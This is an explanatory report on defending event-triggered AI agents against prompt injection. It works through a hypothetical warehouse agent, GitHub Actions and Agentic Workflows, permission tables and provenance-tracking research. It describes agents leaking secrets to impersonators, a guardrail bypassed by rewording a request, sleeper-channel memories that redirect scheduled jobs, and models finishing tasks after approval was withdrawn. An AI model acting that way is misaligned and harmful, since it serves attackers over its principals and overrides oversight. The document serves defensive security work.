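| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

Every model was most likely to act on instructions in skill files and least likely to act on those in web pages. That order is sensible, since a skill file is closer than an email or a web page to an instruction from the principal, but anyone who can edit the file then has a good chance of controlling the agent. The order can also change with the surrounding software. When Sonnet 4.6 ran on another program, Nanobot, 62.5% of attacks by email succeeded, compared with 50.0% of attacks through skill files. These rates are high partly because the researchers had refined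 their attacks against leading models, so they don't indicate how often an average malicious email would work.

Wei and colleagues conclude that agents consider whether a person in the sender's role would plausibly make the request, rather than simply deferring to rank. In one case, a request that seemed to come from the treasurer got an agent to disclose data, while one that seemed to come from the chief financial officer failed. An attacker who wanted the warehouse's price list might therefore do better to impersonate the purchasing clerk than the owner.

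In eight cases with five planted secrets each, an agent running Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets when its files identified colleagues by name and the attacker's email used a matching name. It leaked 19 when the files gave only job titles. Eight cases are few, but the difference suggests that the agent treated a familiar name as proof of identity. Names are easy to find and copy, so the agent's software should also check the sender's address.

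The researchers also compared three fake alerts on a compliance web page, with the same styling and kind of target data. Two told the agent to update a record. Sonnet 4.6 refused both times, although in one case it repeated the attacker's false value in its warning. The third alert contained no command and stated only that one technical identifier did not match another. Sonnet accepted the claim and reported it to a vice president as a serious obstacle. Three alerts and one model cannot establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because models learn to distrust commands from strangers, and a good assistant should notice and report a mismatch during an incident.

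The warehouse agent could fail in the same way. It might well refuse if a stranger emailed it an order to shut down a compressor. If the stranger instead writes that the compressor has failed a safety inspection, the agent has no order to refuse, and because it is responsible for the freezers, it may decide by itself to shut the compressor down. The agent's software would have to treat the failed inspection as unconfirmed and ask the inspector before the agent touches the compressor.

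## Deciding which triggers may start which actions

The false report of a failed inspection would do little harm if no email could lead the agent to operate a compressor. The warehouse's managers can set such limits in advance by writing a table with a row for each trigger and a column for each action class (a group of actions with similar reach, cost and reversibility). When a notification comes in, ordinary code looks up the row for that trigger and gives the agent only the tools the row permits. An email about a freezer therefore gets only the tools allowed for emails, however urgent it sounds.

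### A table for the warehouse

To fill in the table, the managers need to know who can cause each trigger and how well the software can check it. They also need to know how far each action reaches, what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. With invented figures, the actions might compare like this:

| Action class | Whom or what it affects | Likely cost of a mistake | Can the warehouse undo it? |
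|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an invoice as paid | The warehouse's accounts | A debt that nobody collects | Yes, once someone notices |
| Email an outsider | Anyone with an address | Leaked prices or a false promise | No |
| Call a technician | One contractor | €180 | No |
| Restart a compressor | One freezer and its stock | A damaged compressor | Not always |
| Pay a checked account | A supplier the warehouse knows | The amount of the invoice | Usually, through a refund |
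| Pay an unchecked account | Anyone with a bank account | The whole payment | Rarely |

A checked account is one that someone at the warehouse has confirmed by calling the supplier. The list leaves out stopping a compressor because stopping a machine needs different rules from starting one.

For each pair of trigger and action, the managers can imagine the least trustworthy person who can cause the trigger doing so as often as possible. If the warehouse could tolerate the result, the entry is "allow", perhaps with a cap. "Draft only" suits messages whose faults a person can spot by reading them before they go out. "Ask" suits actions that depend on something a person can find out, and the person then approves one specific action, such as a single payment. Everything else is "forbid", including any pair nobody has considered.

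| Trigger | Mark invoice paid | Email an outsider | Call a technician | Restart a compressor | Pay a checked account | Pay an unchecked account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from anyone | Ask | Draft only | Ask | Forbid | Ask | Forbid |
| Signed webhook from the payment provider | Allow | Allow a fixed receipt | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Supplier's row changes to "approved" | Forbid | Draft only | Forbid | Forbid | Ask | Forbid |
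| Approval signed by the finance manager | Forbid | Draft only | Forbid | Forbid | Allow up to €2,000 a day | Ask |
| One freezer probe reads above −10 °C | Forbid | Forbid | Allow once a day | Ask | Forbid | Forbid |
| Goods are warming and the compressor draws no power | Forbid | Forbid | Allow once a day | Allow once | Forbid | Forbid |
| Nightly schedule | Ask | Draft only | Forbid | Forbid | Ask | Forbid |

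Several of these entries are open to dispute. For example, a delivery driver might email about a puddle under a freezer. Forbidding the agent to book a technician in response would waste a useful warning, but allowing it would let anyone who can send an email spend €180 of the warehouse's money. "Ask" is the better entry because someone in the office can walk over and look.

Deciding whether the agent may pay into an unchecked account is harder. In the example from OpenAI's revised Model Spec, the agent asks before paying when bank details have changed. The table forbids the payment when the trigger is an email, because if the agent asked, a stranger's request would reach a busy clerk as a familiar message that can be approved with one click. The clerk should call the supplier and update the list of checked accounts, and the next invoice will then fall under a different column. A warehouse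 that trusts its staff to call every time could reasonably choose "ask".

The two approval rows differ because anyone with write access to the supplier table can enter "approved", whereas the signed statement comes from the manager's device and names the account. But the manager may have signed without anyone calling the supplier, so the agent still needs to ask before making the first payment.

The agent may call a technician on the reading of a single probe. Single probes are often wrong, but the cap limits the cost of false alarms to €180 a day, and the stock is worth far more. The agent may restart the compressor only if a person approves or a second kind of instrument confirms the problem, and it gets only one attempt because repeated restarts can damage the motor.

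The nightly schedule is the trigger that outsiders can least influence, but the agent must still ask a person before making a payment on that schedule. The fact that it is midnight is no evidence that the warehouse owes anyone money. A person can approve the night's payments as a batch in the morning.

The receipt is the only email the agent may send by itself. Code fills in the invoice number and sends the receipt to the address on file, so neither the model nor the customer can change the wording.

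### What each GitHub event brings with it

GitHub has had to make decisions like these for millions of projects. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs a workflow, which is a file of steps stored with the project's code, when a chosen event occurs. Each run gets a temporary token for acting on the repository, and it may also get secrets, such as the password for publishing a new release. What a run can use depends on the event:

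| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Whose workflow file runs | What the run can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| push (new code arrives) | People and programs with write access | The one in the pushed code | Secrets, and a token with the permissions set for the workflow |
| pull_request from a fork (a change proposed from an outsider's copy) | Anyone with an account | The one in the proposed change | A read-only token and no secrets |
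| pull_request_target (the same proposal) | Anyone with an account | The repository's own | Secrets, and a token that can write |
| issues | Anyone with an account | The repository's own | Secrets, and a token with the permissions set for the workflow |
| issue_comment | Anyone with an account | The repository's own | The same as for issues |

With pull_request, the outsider controls both the code and the workflow file, so GitHub gives the run very little access. This also kept maintainers from labelling outsiders' proposals automatically (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). To solve this, GitHub added pull_request_target in 2020. It runs the repository's own workflow, which can safely hold a powerful token as long as it only adds labels. If the workflow also downloads and runs the proposed code, for example to test it, the outsider's code can reach the repository's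 secrets. GitHub's security researchers described this mistake in 2021 as a "pwn request".

A careless workflow can run text from an issue or comment as code. On September 1, 2026, somebody posted issues, pull requests and comments with hidden shell commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a shell script. The security company Radware found evidence that they had run in two cases. This attack didn't require a language model, but when a workflow gives the text to a model that can run commands, as Cline's did, the attacker doesn't need a script with that flaw.

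The table of rights also understates what a run with a weak token can do, because a shared cache can give it access to the release workflow, as at Cline. Houwing notes that Khan had demonstrated this in 2024 with a run that had a read-only token and no secrets. An entry in a policy table limits an action's reach only if the software has no indirect route of this kind.

Defaults matter because few people change them. Workflow tokens could originally write to almost everything in a repository. In February 2023, GitHub made them read-only by default for new organizations and repositories, but owners of older ones had to make the change themselves.

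### Rules about who may start a run

Until recently, everyone who could write to a GitHub repository could also start its workflows. An attacker with a stolen account could alter a workflow file and push the commit, and GitHub would run the new version. In June 2026, GitHub released a preview of workflow execution protections, which let an administrator list the people and events that may start workflows. GitHub checks the list before a run begins, so changing the workflow file doesn't bypass it.

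GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two kinds of rules. Actor rules name people, roles such as "Admin", or programs such as GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. Event rules name events such as push or pull_request_target. An administrator can therefore let a contributor write code without letting them run anything.

The version that GitHub released for general use on September 17 can also target single workflow files. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, gives the example of a team that reserves deploy.yml for a named group and leaves the tests open to every contributor. This comes close to the warehouse's table, since the workflow file largely determines what happens next. It determines the steps of an ordinary workflow, but when the workflow runs an agent, the file determines only the tools and permissions, and the model chooses among them.

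Administrators can test a rule in "evaluate mode", which records the runs the rule would have blocked but lets them proceed. The warehouse could test its table the same way for a couple of weeks and count how often the agent would have asked for approval. If it would have asked forty times a day, people will soon approve requests without reading them.

GitHub also decided to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company moved the start from November 2 to December 2, 2026, and scheduled two two-hour trial periods in November so that maintainers could see what would break. Administrators can still allow the event for particular workflow files. Private repositories keep the old behavior, presumably because outsiders cannot normally propose changes to them.

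These rules check the actor and the event but not the text. If a project wants an agent to sort strangers' issues, it has to let strangers start that agent, and the actor rule then offers no protection. An attacker who steals an account on the list also passes the check. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes a different safeguard, which GitHub added in July 2026. When GitHub considers a run in a public repository potentially malicious, it pauses the run until someone with write access approves it in a logged-in web session. An attacker with only a stolen token could not give that approval. GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies such runs, so maintainers cannot tell how many attacks it misses.

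### An agent that can only propose

GitHub's product for running AI agents on such events is called Agentic Workflows. A maintainer describes the job in ordinary English, and a compiler turns the description into a normal GitHub workflow with fixed limits. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub released it for general use on October 28, 2026. A run goes roughly like this:

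1. Code checks who caused the event. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or a higher role can start a run by default, and pull requests from forks cannot start one unless the maintainer allows those forks. The role check covers pushes, issues and pull requests but skips schedules.
2. Code cleans the text of the event. Among other things, it removes control characters, links to unapproved sites and anything beyond half a megabyte.
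3. The agent works with read-only permissions. A firewall limits which websites it can reach, and it has no access to the keys for GitHub or for the model.
4. When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a change, it records the request as structured data. It has no means of carrying out the request itself.
5. After the agent has finished, another model looks through the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the run ends there.
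6. Separate jobs apply the limits that the maintainer has set, clean the text again and make the changes. Each job has only the write permission it needs.

GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the design assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. If a maintainer limits an agent to three pull requests per run, it can open only three even if an attacker has completely taken it over. The model in step 5 is a weaker barrier than the limits in step 6 because, like the agent, it reads text that the attacker may have influenced. Under GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the model has no write permissions, so an attacker who fools it gets past one check but gains no new powers.

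The separation doesn't ensure that a permitted write is appropriate. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) says that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits. Maintainers can also give up much of the protection, which doesn't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs they add, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A project that wants help with strangers' issues has to turn off the role check, a step GitHub calls high-risk in a public repository.

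### The agent that read too much

In the summer of 2026, the security company Noma showed how an Agentic Workflow could cause harm through a write its owner had permitted. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and posted a comment in reply. It could read both the organization's public and private repositories. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes the researchers' test issue, which looked like a request from the sales leadership. The agent fetched README files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents as a public comment.

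The researchers needed no account in the organization. Levi, in *GitLost*, attributes the leak to a flaw in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* mainly blames a workflow with too many permissions, along with a weak guardrail, which the researchers bypassed by trying different wordings until one containing "additionally" worked.

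Both readings are partly right. The owner had no need to give an agent that answers public issues access to private code. But the product's checks were also poorly suited to this attack. The agent was triggered when the organization's own automation assigned the issue, so a check on who caused the event could easily find a trusted actor even though a stranger had written the text. Posting one comment was within the limits. A filter that looks for passwords or malicious code would usually find none in a README file.

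The warehouse's table has the same gap, because it lists what the agent may do and leaves out what it may read. A clerk who skims a polite draft to a customer might not notice that it quotes another customer's prices. The table therefore needs one more column:

| Trigger | What the agent may read |
|---|---|
| Email from anyone | Earlier mail with the same address, and the public price list |
| Signed webhook from the payment provider | The invoice it names |
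| Either kind of supplier approval | That supplier's record and open invoices |
| Either kind of freezer alarm | Temperature and power readings, and the technician's phone number |
| Nightly schedule | Open invoices, but no new mail |

If a thief writes from a supplier's stolen mailbox, the agent can now reveal only mail that the thief could already read there. But the agent can also no longer look up a new customer's order when the customer writes from a different address, so a clerk has to do that.

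### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test than a full table. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three within a session (a run that begins with a fresh context). If it needs all three, it should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. A typical theft needs all three in sequence, because the attacker's text has to get in, reach something valuable and get it out. The workflow that Noma tested had all three.

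An agent that starts on any incoming email has property A from the beginning. If it also has access to the warehouse's records and can send mail, it breaks the rule. The warehouse can fix this in three ways.

It can drop A by passing on only mail from senders it trusts, but this shuts out new customers and still admits mail from a thief who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox. It can drop B, which leaves the agent with little information beyond the opening hours. Or it can drop C, so that the agent reads mail and records but only writes drafts. The email row mostly uses this third option, since every action with an outside effect is marked "draft only", "ask" or "forbid".

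But Meta's properties are coarse. Property C covers both labelling an email and emptying the bank account, and property B covers both one supplier's phone number and the entire accounts. Under a strict reading, the rule would stop the email agent from labelling a message after it had looked at a customer's invoice, though few managers would object to the label. The warehouse's table takes longer to write because it draws these distinctions.

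A more serious objection is that any two of the properties can be enough to cause harm:

- With A and B, an agent that only writes summaries can include a false task from a stranger's email, and an employee may carry it out.
- With A and C, an agent without any private data can still promise refunds to hundreds of strangers in the company's name.
- With B and C, an agent that reads nothing but the warehouse's own probes can restart a compressor because of a loose cable.

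Meta also counts an agent as lacking C if it can send mail only to trusted recipients. The invoice emails that Sublime found asked for this kind of message, sent to what looked like an internal company address.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". Meta is more careful in its own text, where it limits the rule to the worst consequences of prompt injection and excludes the agent's mistakes, excessive privileges and false information in its answers. Meta also warns that a user may approve something blindly.

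The rule is hard to apply to triggered agents, and Meta acknowledges this difficulty with background processes. Meta relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, but nobody may be watching when an event starts a run at night. It hopes that other agents might eventually do the supervising, but for now it prefers human approval and ordinary software limits. The rule seems most useful as a warning to whoever sets up an agent that one with all three properties needs another look. Having only two doesn't show that an agent is safe.

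### Fixed tables and generated policies

A fixed table is easy to audit. Anyone can look up whether an email may start a payment, and if something goes wrong, the record shows which entry permitted it and who wrote that entry. GitHub (2026) makes a similar case for its central rules, arguing that settings spread over many workflow files are hard to audit and easy to get wrong.

A table leaves out context. Under the warehouse's table, a probe reading of −5 °C triggers a technician visit even if the staff announced yesterday that they would defrost that freezer today. The table also allows a €1,900 payment to a checked supplier for goods that never arrived. The managers can add conditions for such cases, but with enough exceptions the table becomes as hard to read as a program.

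The alternative is to generate a policy for each task. Suppose the finance manager types, "Pay Arctic Parts' March invoice." A language model could turn this into a policy that permits only one payment, of the amount on that invoice, to that supplier's checked account. The software enforces the policy while the agent works. This policy is narrower than any row in the table, and nobody had to foresee the task.

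Generating a policy for each task works well when the generator can rely on a request from the principal. A triggered agent has only a saved prompt, such as "handle incoming mail", and the email itself. If the generator reads only the prompt, its policy must cover everything that handling mail might involve, so it will be about as broad as the table of triggers and permitted actions. If the generator also reads the email, it can fit the policy to the case, but the sender can then influence the policy. For example, a stranger might write that the manager has agreed to send this year's price list to a new auditor. If the generator accepts this claim, it will permit the message to the auditor, and the agent can leak the prices without violating the policy.

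The warehouse can use both if the generated policy is only able to narrow the fixed one. Let F be the set of actions that the table permits for a trigger, and let G(x) be the set that the generator permits after reading the payload x. The agent may take only actions in both sets:

permitted actions = F ∩ G(x) ⊆ F

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so no email can give the agent permissions that the table doesn't grant, whatever it causes the generator to output. For instance, when an approval starts a run, the table might permit payments of up to €2,000 to any checked account, while the generator limits this run to the supplier named in the approval. Under the same condition, the generator may tighten "ask" and "draft only" but never turn them into "allow".

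This gives up part of the appeal of generated policies. If an unusual but legitimate request falls outside F, the generator cannot permit it, and a person has to deal with it. That is probably acceptable for payments. It would be less acceptable for an agent that investigates software faults, because the managers could hardly list the useful actions in advance and would end up with a very broad F.

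An attacker can also exploit the narrowing. A maintenance note claiming that freezer 3 is empty might lead the generator to rule out calling a technician, and the stock would then spoil without anyone forging an alarm. For the freezer rows, the warehouse should use the table alone to decide whether to make the call, and accept that a technician will sometimes arrive during a defrost.

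## Tying a permission to its event through delays and chains

The warehouse's table lets an approval signed by the finance manager start payments of up to €2,000 a day. Software checks the table when the approval arrives, but the payment may go out an hour later, after the agent has read a dozen emails and handed the job to another program. The bank receives only a payment order and a valid access token. Nothing in the order shows which approval authorized it, or whether there was one.

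### A proof for every action

*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for services such as IFTTT, which then ran about a billion rules a month for 11 million users. IFTTT held a token for each service its users connected, so an attacker who broke into IFTTT could act on their accounts without waiting for a trigger. The tokens also allowed more than the rules did. With the permissions IFTTT requested, the researchers could delete files from Google Drive, which no IFTTT action did, and replace the software on an internet-connected chip.

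Under the principle they call Decentralized Action Integrity, a platform can carry out only actions from rules the user has made, and only if it can prove that the trigger occurred a short time ago. Their test system, DTAP, runs the rules on a cloud service that nobody has to trust and leaves the setup to an app on the user's phone. For a rule that emails each new item on a shopping list to a fixed address, it works like this:

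1. The user connects the list service and the email service through the app. Each service gives the app a broad token, which stays on the phone and serves only to request narrower ones.
2. The user picks the trigger and the action. The list service issues a token that only allows its holder to subscribe to new items.
3. The app tells the email service which trigger, user, function and parameters belong to the rule, and passes on the list service's certificate for checking signatures. The email service stores these details and issues a token for that one function.
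4. The app hands both narrow tokens to the cloud service.
5. When the user adds an item, the list service sends the cloud service a signed statement with the trigger's name, the item, the user's ID, the time and a lifetime.
6. The cloud service forwards the statement to the email service, along with the token for sending the email.
7. The email service checks the token and the signature, and compares the trigger, user, function and parameters with the stored rule. The statement must be newer than the last one from the list service, and it must not have expired:

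now − time of the statement ≤ lifetime

DTAP sends proof of the event to the service that acts, whereas a webhook signature would have proved it only to the cloud service. An attacker who takes over the cloud service can therefore send only the emails that real list items call for, but can still read the data passing through and hold back notifications. DTAP also offers no protection if the list service signs an event that never happened.

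Rules with a threshold need one more check. If a rule starts the air conditioning above 80 degrees, a dishonest platform could try to trigger it by forwarding a genuine signed reading of 60. DTAP therefore has the acting service also check the reading against the threshold. A compressor's controller could similarly restart the compressor only if the signed reading it receives is above −10 °C.

Signing and checking added less than 15 ms to each run. Throughput fell from 96.5 to 94.0 requests per second, or 2.5%, which is less than the standard deviation of either measurement. Developers who use the researchers' library add one line of code for each function they want to protect. Adoption is harder because every service that reports events has to sign them, and every service that acts has to check them.

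### When a model chooses the action

DTAP relies on the user choosing the function and its parameters during setup. If the warehouse's standing instruction is "deal with newly approved suppliers", the model chooses the function and parameters later, and the bank has no stored rule to compare them with. The warehouse could ask for a token that covers any payment, but the signed statement would then prove only that some approval occurred. An agent misled by an email could attach that statement to a payment to someone other than the approved supplier.

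DTAP statements also expire too quickly for agents. They last a few hundred milliseconds, while a model may work for minutes and a person may take until the next morning to answer a question. A longer lifetime would cause problems with the rule that each statement must be newer than the last. If the agent handles two approvals at once and finishes the 10:05 one first, the bank will reject the 10:00 one as old. The bank would instead have to record which approvals it has already used.

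For payments, the warehouse can still largely tie the permission to its event. The signed approval names the supplier and the account, so the payment service can check that the money is going to that account. It can also check that the amount matches an open invoice and that the day's total stays below €2,000. The model chooses which invoice to pay and when, but not who gets the money. This works because code can compare a payment with an approval. It's much harder to write code that checks whether the text of an email to a customer fits the event that prompted it.

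### Content that takes effect under a later trigger

An event can influence an agent long after the agent has handled it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe a "sleeper channel", in which untrusted content comes in through one trigger and the agent stores it as a memory, skill, file or scheduled job. The content takes effect later through another trigger, with no further action by the attacker.

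In their main example, an attacker emails an OpenClaw agent a tip about a useful daily health check, with a web address for the results. The agent summarizes the email in its long-term memory. Days later the owner says, "set up that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner create such jobs, but the owner did ask for this one, so the agent is a confused deputy, using the owner's authority on the attacker's behalf. From then on the clock triggers the job, and in the warehouse's table the clock is the trigger that outsiders can least influence.

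In a small trial, the researchers gave a model the stored note, OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content, and the owner's request. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10. The trial used only one model and one scenario, so it can't establish a general failure rate. But the failure is easy to understand, because the owner did want the health check and only the address was wrong.

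Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate outside the model that tracks provenance. Every item the agent handles carries a set of sources, each consisting of a channel, a person and a device. An item b made from the inputs a₁ to aₙ inherits all their sources:

P(b) = P(a₁) ∪ P(a₂) ∪ … ∪ P(aₙ)

The set of sources can grow but never shrink. The note has the stranger's email as a source, and the job has both that email and the owner's request. The model can't remove the email from the set by rephrasing the note, because its output inherits the sources of everything in its context.

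Before any action with a lasting or outside effect, the gate computes a digest, a short string that depends on every detail of the action:

D = H(kind of action, inputs, arguments, target, device)

H is a hash function like the one behind webhook signatures. The gate allows the action if all its sources are on the owner's trusted list, or if the owner has approved this exact digest. The approval expires, can be used only once, and comes from a separate device that the model cannot write to. If the agent changes one character of the address after the owner has approved the job, the digest changes and the approval no longer matches.

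Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate works if seven conditions hold. One is that every read and write passes through the gate's checkpoints, so a skill that writes directly to the disk would escape it. Their code covers five of the ten checkpoints and passes 42 tests. They have published a plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops on a running agent and how much legitimate work it holds up, but they have not yet carried it out.

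Two weaknesses are apparent without measurements. One is the reliance on the owner's review. The owner approves the creation of a daily job once, and the scheduler may then run it every day without asking again. The owner also has to notice a wrong address in the details on the screen. The other weakness is that everything in the agent's context counts as an input. After the warehouse agent reads one stranger's email at nine, it would need approval for every consequential action in the rest of that session, including a call to the technician about a freezer. Starting a fresh session for each event would help only until the agent looked something up in its memory.

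### Tracking data through the agent

Researchers call this build-up of labels "label creep". *Sightline* (2026) presents a way to estimate which inputs actually affected a tool call, so that the call keeps only their labels. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, it removed more of the excess labels than seven other methods, and no attack got past a policy that used its labels. But safety then depends on an estimate that could omit an important label, which cannot happen when the call keeps the labels of all its inputs.

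CaMeL limits what untrusted text can affect by planning before it reads any. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as an amount or an address. An interpreter runs the program, labels the values, and checks a policy before each tool call. An email can therefore change a value but cannot add a step. If the finance manager asks the agent to pay Arctic Parts' March invoice, a forged invoice could still supply the wrong account number. The policy would have to block that payment, for instance by accepting only checked accounts.

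FIDES lets the planning model keep choosing steps as results come in. It labels content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, hides some untrusted values from the planner, and blocks tool calls that the labels rule out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss of usefulness. Microsoft has since built FIDES into its Agent Framework.

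For a triggered agent, CaMeL would have to plan from the saved prompt. The prompt "When the manager approves a supplier, pay its open invoices" is specific enough to plan from, but "handle incoming mail" is too vague.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a system that learns what normal runs look like. It records where each argument of each tool call came from and checks a new call in up to three stages. First, a classifier compares the pattern of sources with earlier runs. If the result is ambiguous, a lookup checks whether the agent has used these recipients or accounts before and whether they came from trusted sources this time. A language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request.

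One example shows what provenance adds to a list of permitted recipients. In some tasks the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily, while in others the instruction to email the same address comes from an injection. A list must either include Lily and let the attack through, or exclude her and block legitimate mail. Agent-Sentry can determine whether her address came from the user's request or from something the agent read.

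The researchers compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and with Progent, which enforces written rules about tools, on tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn:

| System | Successful injections blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 s |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 s |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 s |
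| Agent-Sentry with fixed detectors, new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 s |
| Agent-Sentry with fixed detectors, runs it had already seen | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.5 s |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row, but the fourth row is a better guide to how the system would handle new events. At that rate, in a warehouse with 100 legitimate events a day, the system would block about 13 of them. The data also cover only 126 legitimate runs across seven agents.

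CaMeL's 31% also needs context. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the system's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest. Much of the difference is probably due to AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, a type on which CaMeL completed nothing in an earlier test. AgentDojo's attacks may also be too weak to separate good defenses from poor ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival system on one part of the benchmark, and all the models resisted all 105 attacks even with both systems' policies switched off. With the policies on, the rival completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

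Agent-Sentry also has the weakness, which CaMeL avoids, of relying on the model that drives the agent to label where its arguments came from. An attacker may have influenced that model, and the software can check only some of the labels against the source texts. Sequeira and Iqbal add that their final stage won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number, which is the kind of email the warehouse is worried about.

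Dividing the work among agents may be a simpler remedy for lost usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss. The warehouse could have one agent that reads mail and another that makes payments and never sees mail, so labels from strangers' emails would rarely interfere with a payment.

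### When an action causes the next event

Dividing work among agents creates chains in which one agent's action triggers another agent. For example, if a mail agent copies suppliers' details from emails into a database, a stranger's email can start the agent that watches the supplier table.

Surbatovich and colleagues studied accidental chains of this kind in IFTTT rules. For example, one rule might save any photo the user is tagged in to a folder, and another might publish each new file in that folder on the user's page. The second rule looks safe if only the user adds files to the folder. Together, the two rules let anyone publish a photo on the user's page by tagging the user in it.

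With fixed rules, an analyst can find chains of rules by drawing an arrow from each rule to any other rule that its action can trigger. A chain deserves only as much trust as its least trusted event, and a loop of arrows means that the rules could keep triggering each other. For an agent, the analyst has to draw an arrow from every tool the agent may use, because it might choose any of them. Maloyan and Namiot note that some agents also write new skills for themselves, which studies of fixed rules do not cover.

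The warehouse could keep a chain from gaining permissions by passing limits along with the work. Let F₁ be the actions that the table permits for the original trigger, and F₂ to Fₙ those for the triggers that follow. The last agent in the chain may then take only the actions in

F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

with the stricter entry applying wherever two rows differ. An email can then never lead to a compressor restart, however many agents handle it on the way.

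This rule is too strict when a person makes a decision partway through the chain. If a supplier's email leads the finance manager to check the details and sign an approval, the rule would make the agent ask again before paying, because the chain began with an email. A principal's decision about a specific action should start a new chain.

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar exception. Their system attaches signed labels that stay with untrusted data when one agent passes it to another. It stopped all 24 kinds of attack they tried but let through only 67% of legitimate tasks. When they added an audited way to promote data to trusted status, completion of legitimate tasks rose to 100% and the attacks still failed. The agent must not control the promotion step.

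Loops can arise without an attacker. The warehouse sends a customer a receipt, the customer's mailbox returns an automatic reply, and the reply starts the mail agent. The table limits that agent to drafts, so the loop ends there, though it leaves useless drafts behind. Many automatic replies carry a header that identifies them, and the trigger can ignore those. GitHub prevents most loops in its own service by not starting new workflows on events that a workflow caused with its temporary token. For other chains, the software can pass along the original event's identifier and a count of the steps since, and stop when the count exceeds a limit.

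None of this helps when the agent's action causes the next event through a physical effect. Suppose restarting the compressor in freezer 1 overloads a shared circuit, and the compressor in freezer 2 stops. Freezer 2 warms up, its alarm triggers the agent, and restarting that compressor stops the one in freezer 1 again. The new temperature reading has no identifier that links it to the earlier restart. If "allow once" in the table means once per alarm, the agent could alternate between the two freezers all night. The limit should therefore apply to the equipment over a period, such as one restart per circuit every six hours.

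### When a permission should end

An access token usually has an expiry time, but the reason for the permission may disappear sooner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and notes that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that several widely used coding agents can keep a user's approval in force after the task that justified it has ended.

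A permission can end when the work it was granted for is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that withdraws a coding agent's access to a resource once the part of the task that needed it is over. In a small test, PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to use such access, while a comparison system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. In the warehouse, permission to restart a compressor could end when the freezer is cold again, and permission to pay an invoice could end when the bank accepts the payment. But people who are asked to renew permissions too often tire of it and start granting broad, permanent ones.

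Sometimes a principal withdraws permission while the agent is still working. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how five models cope with this in 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only as long as the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often it completed the task without valid permission:

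| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

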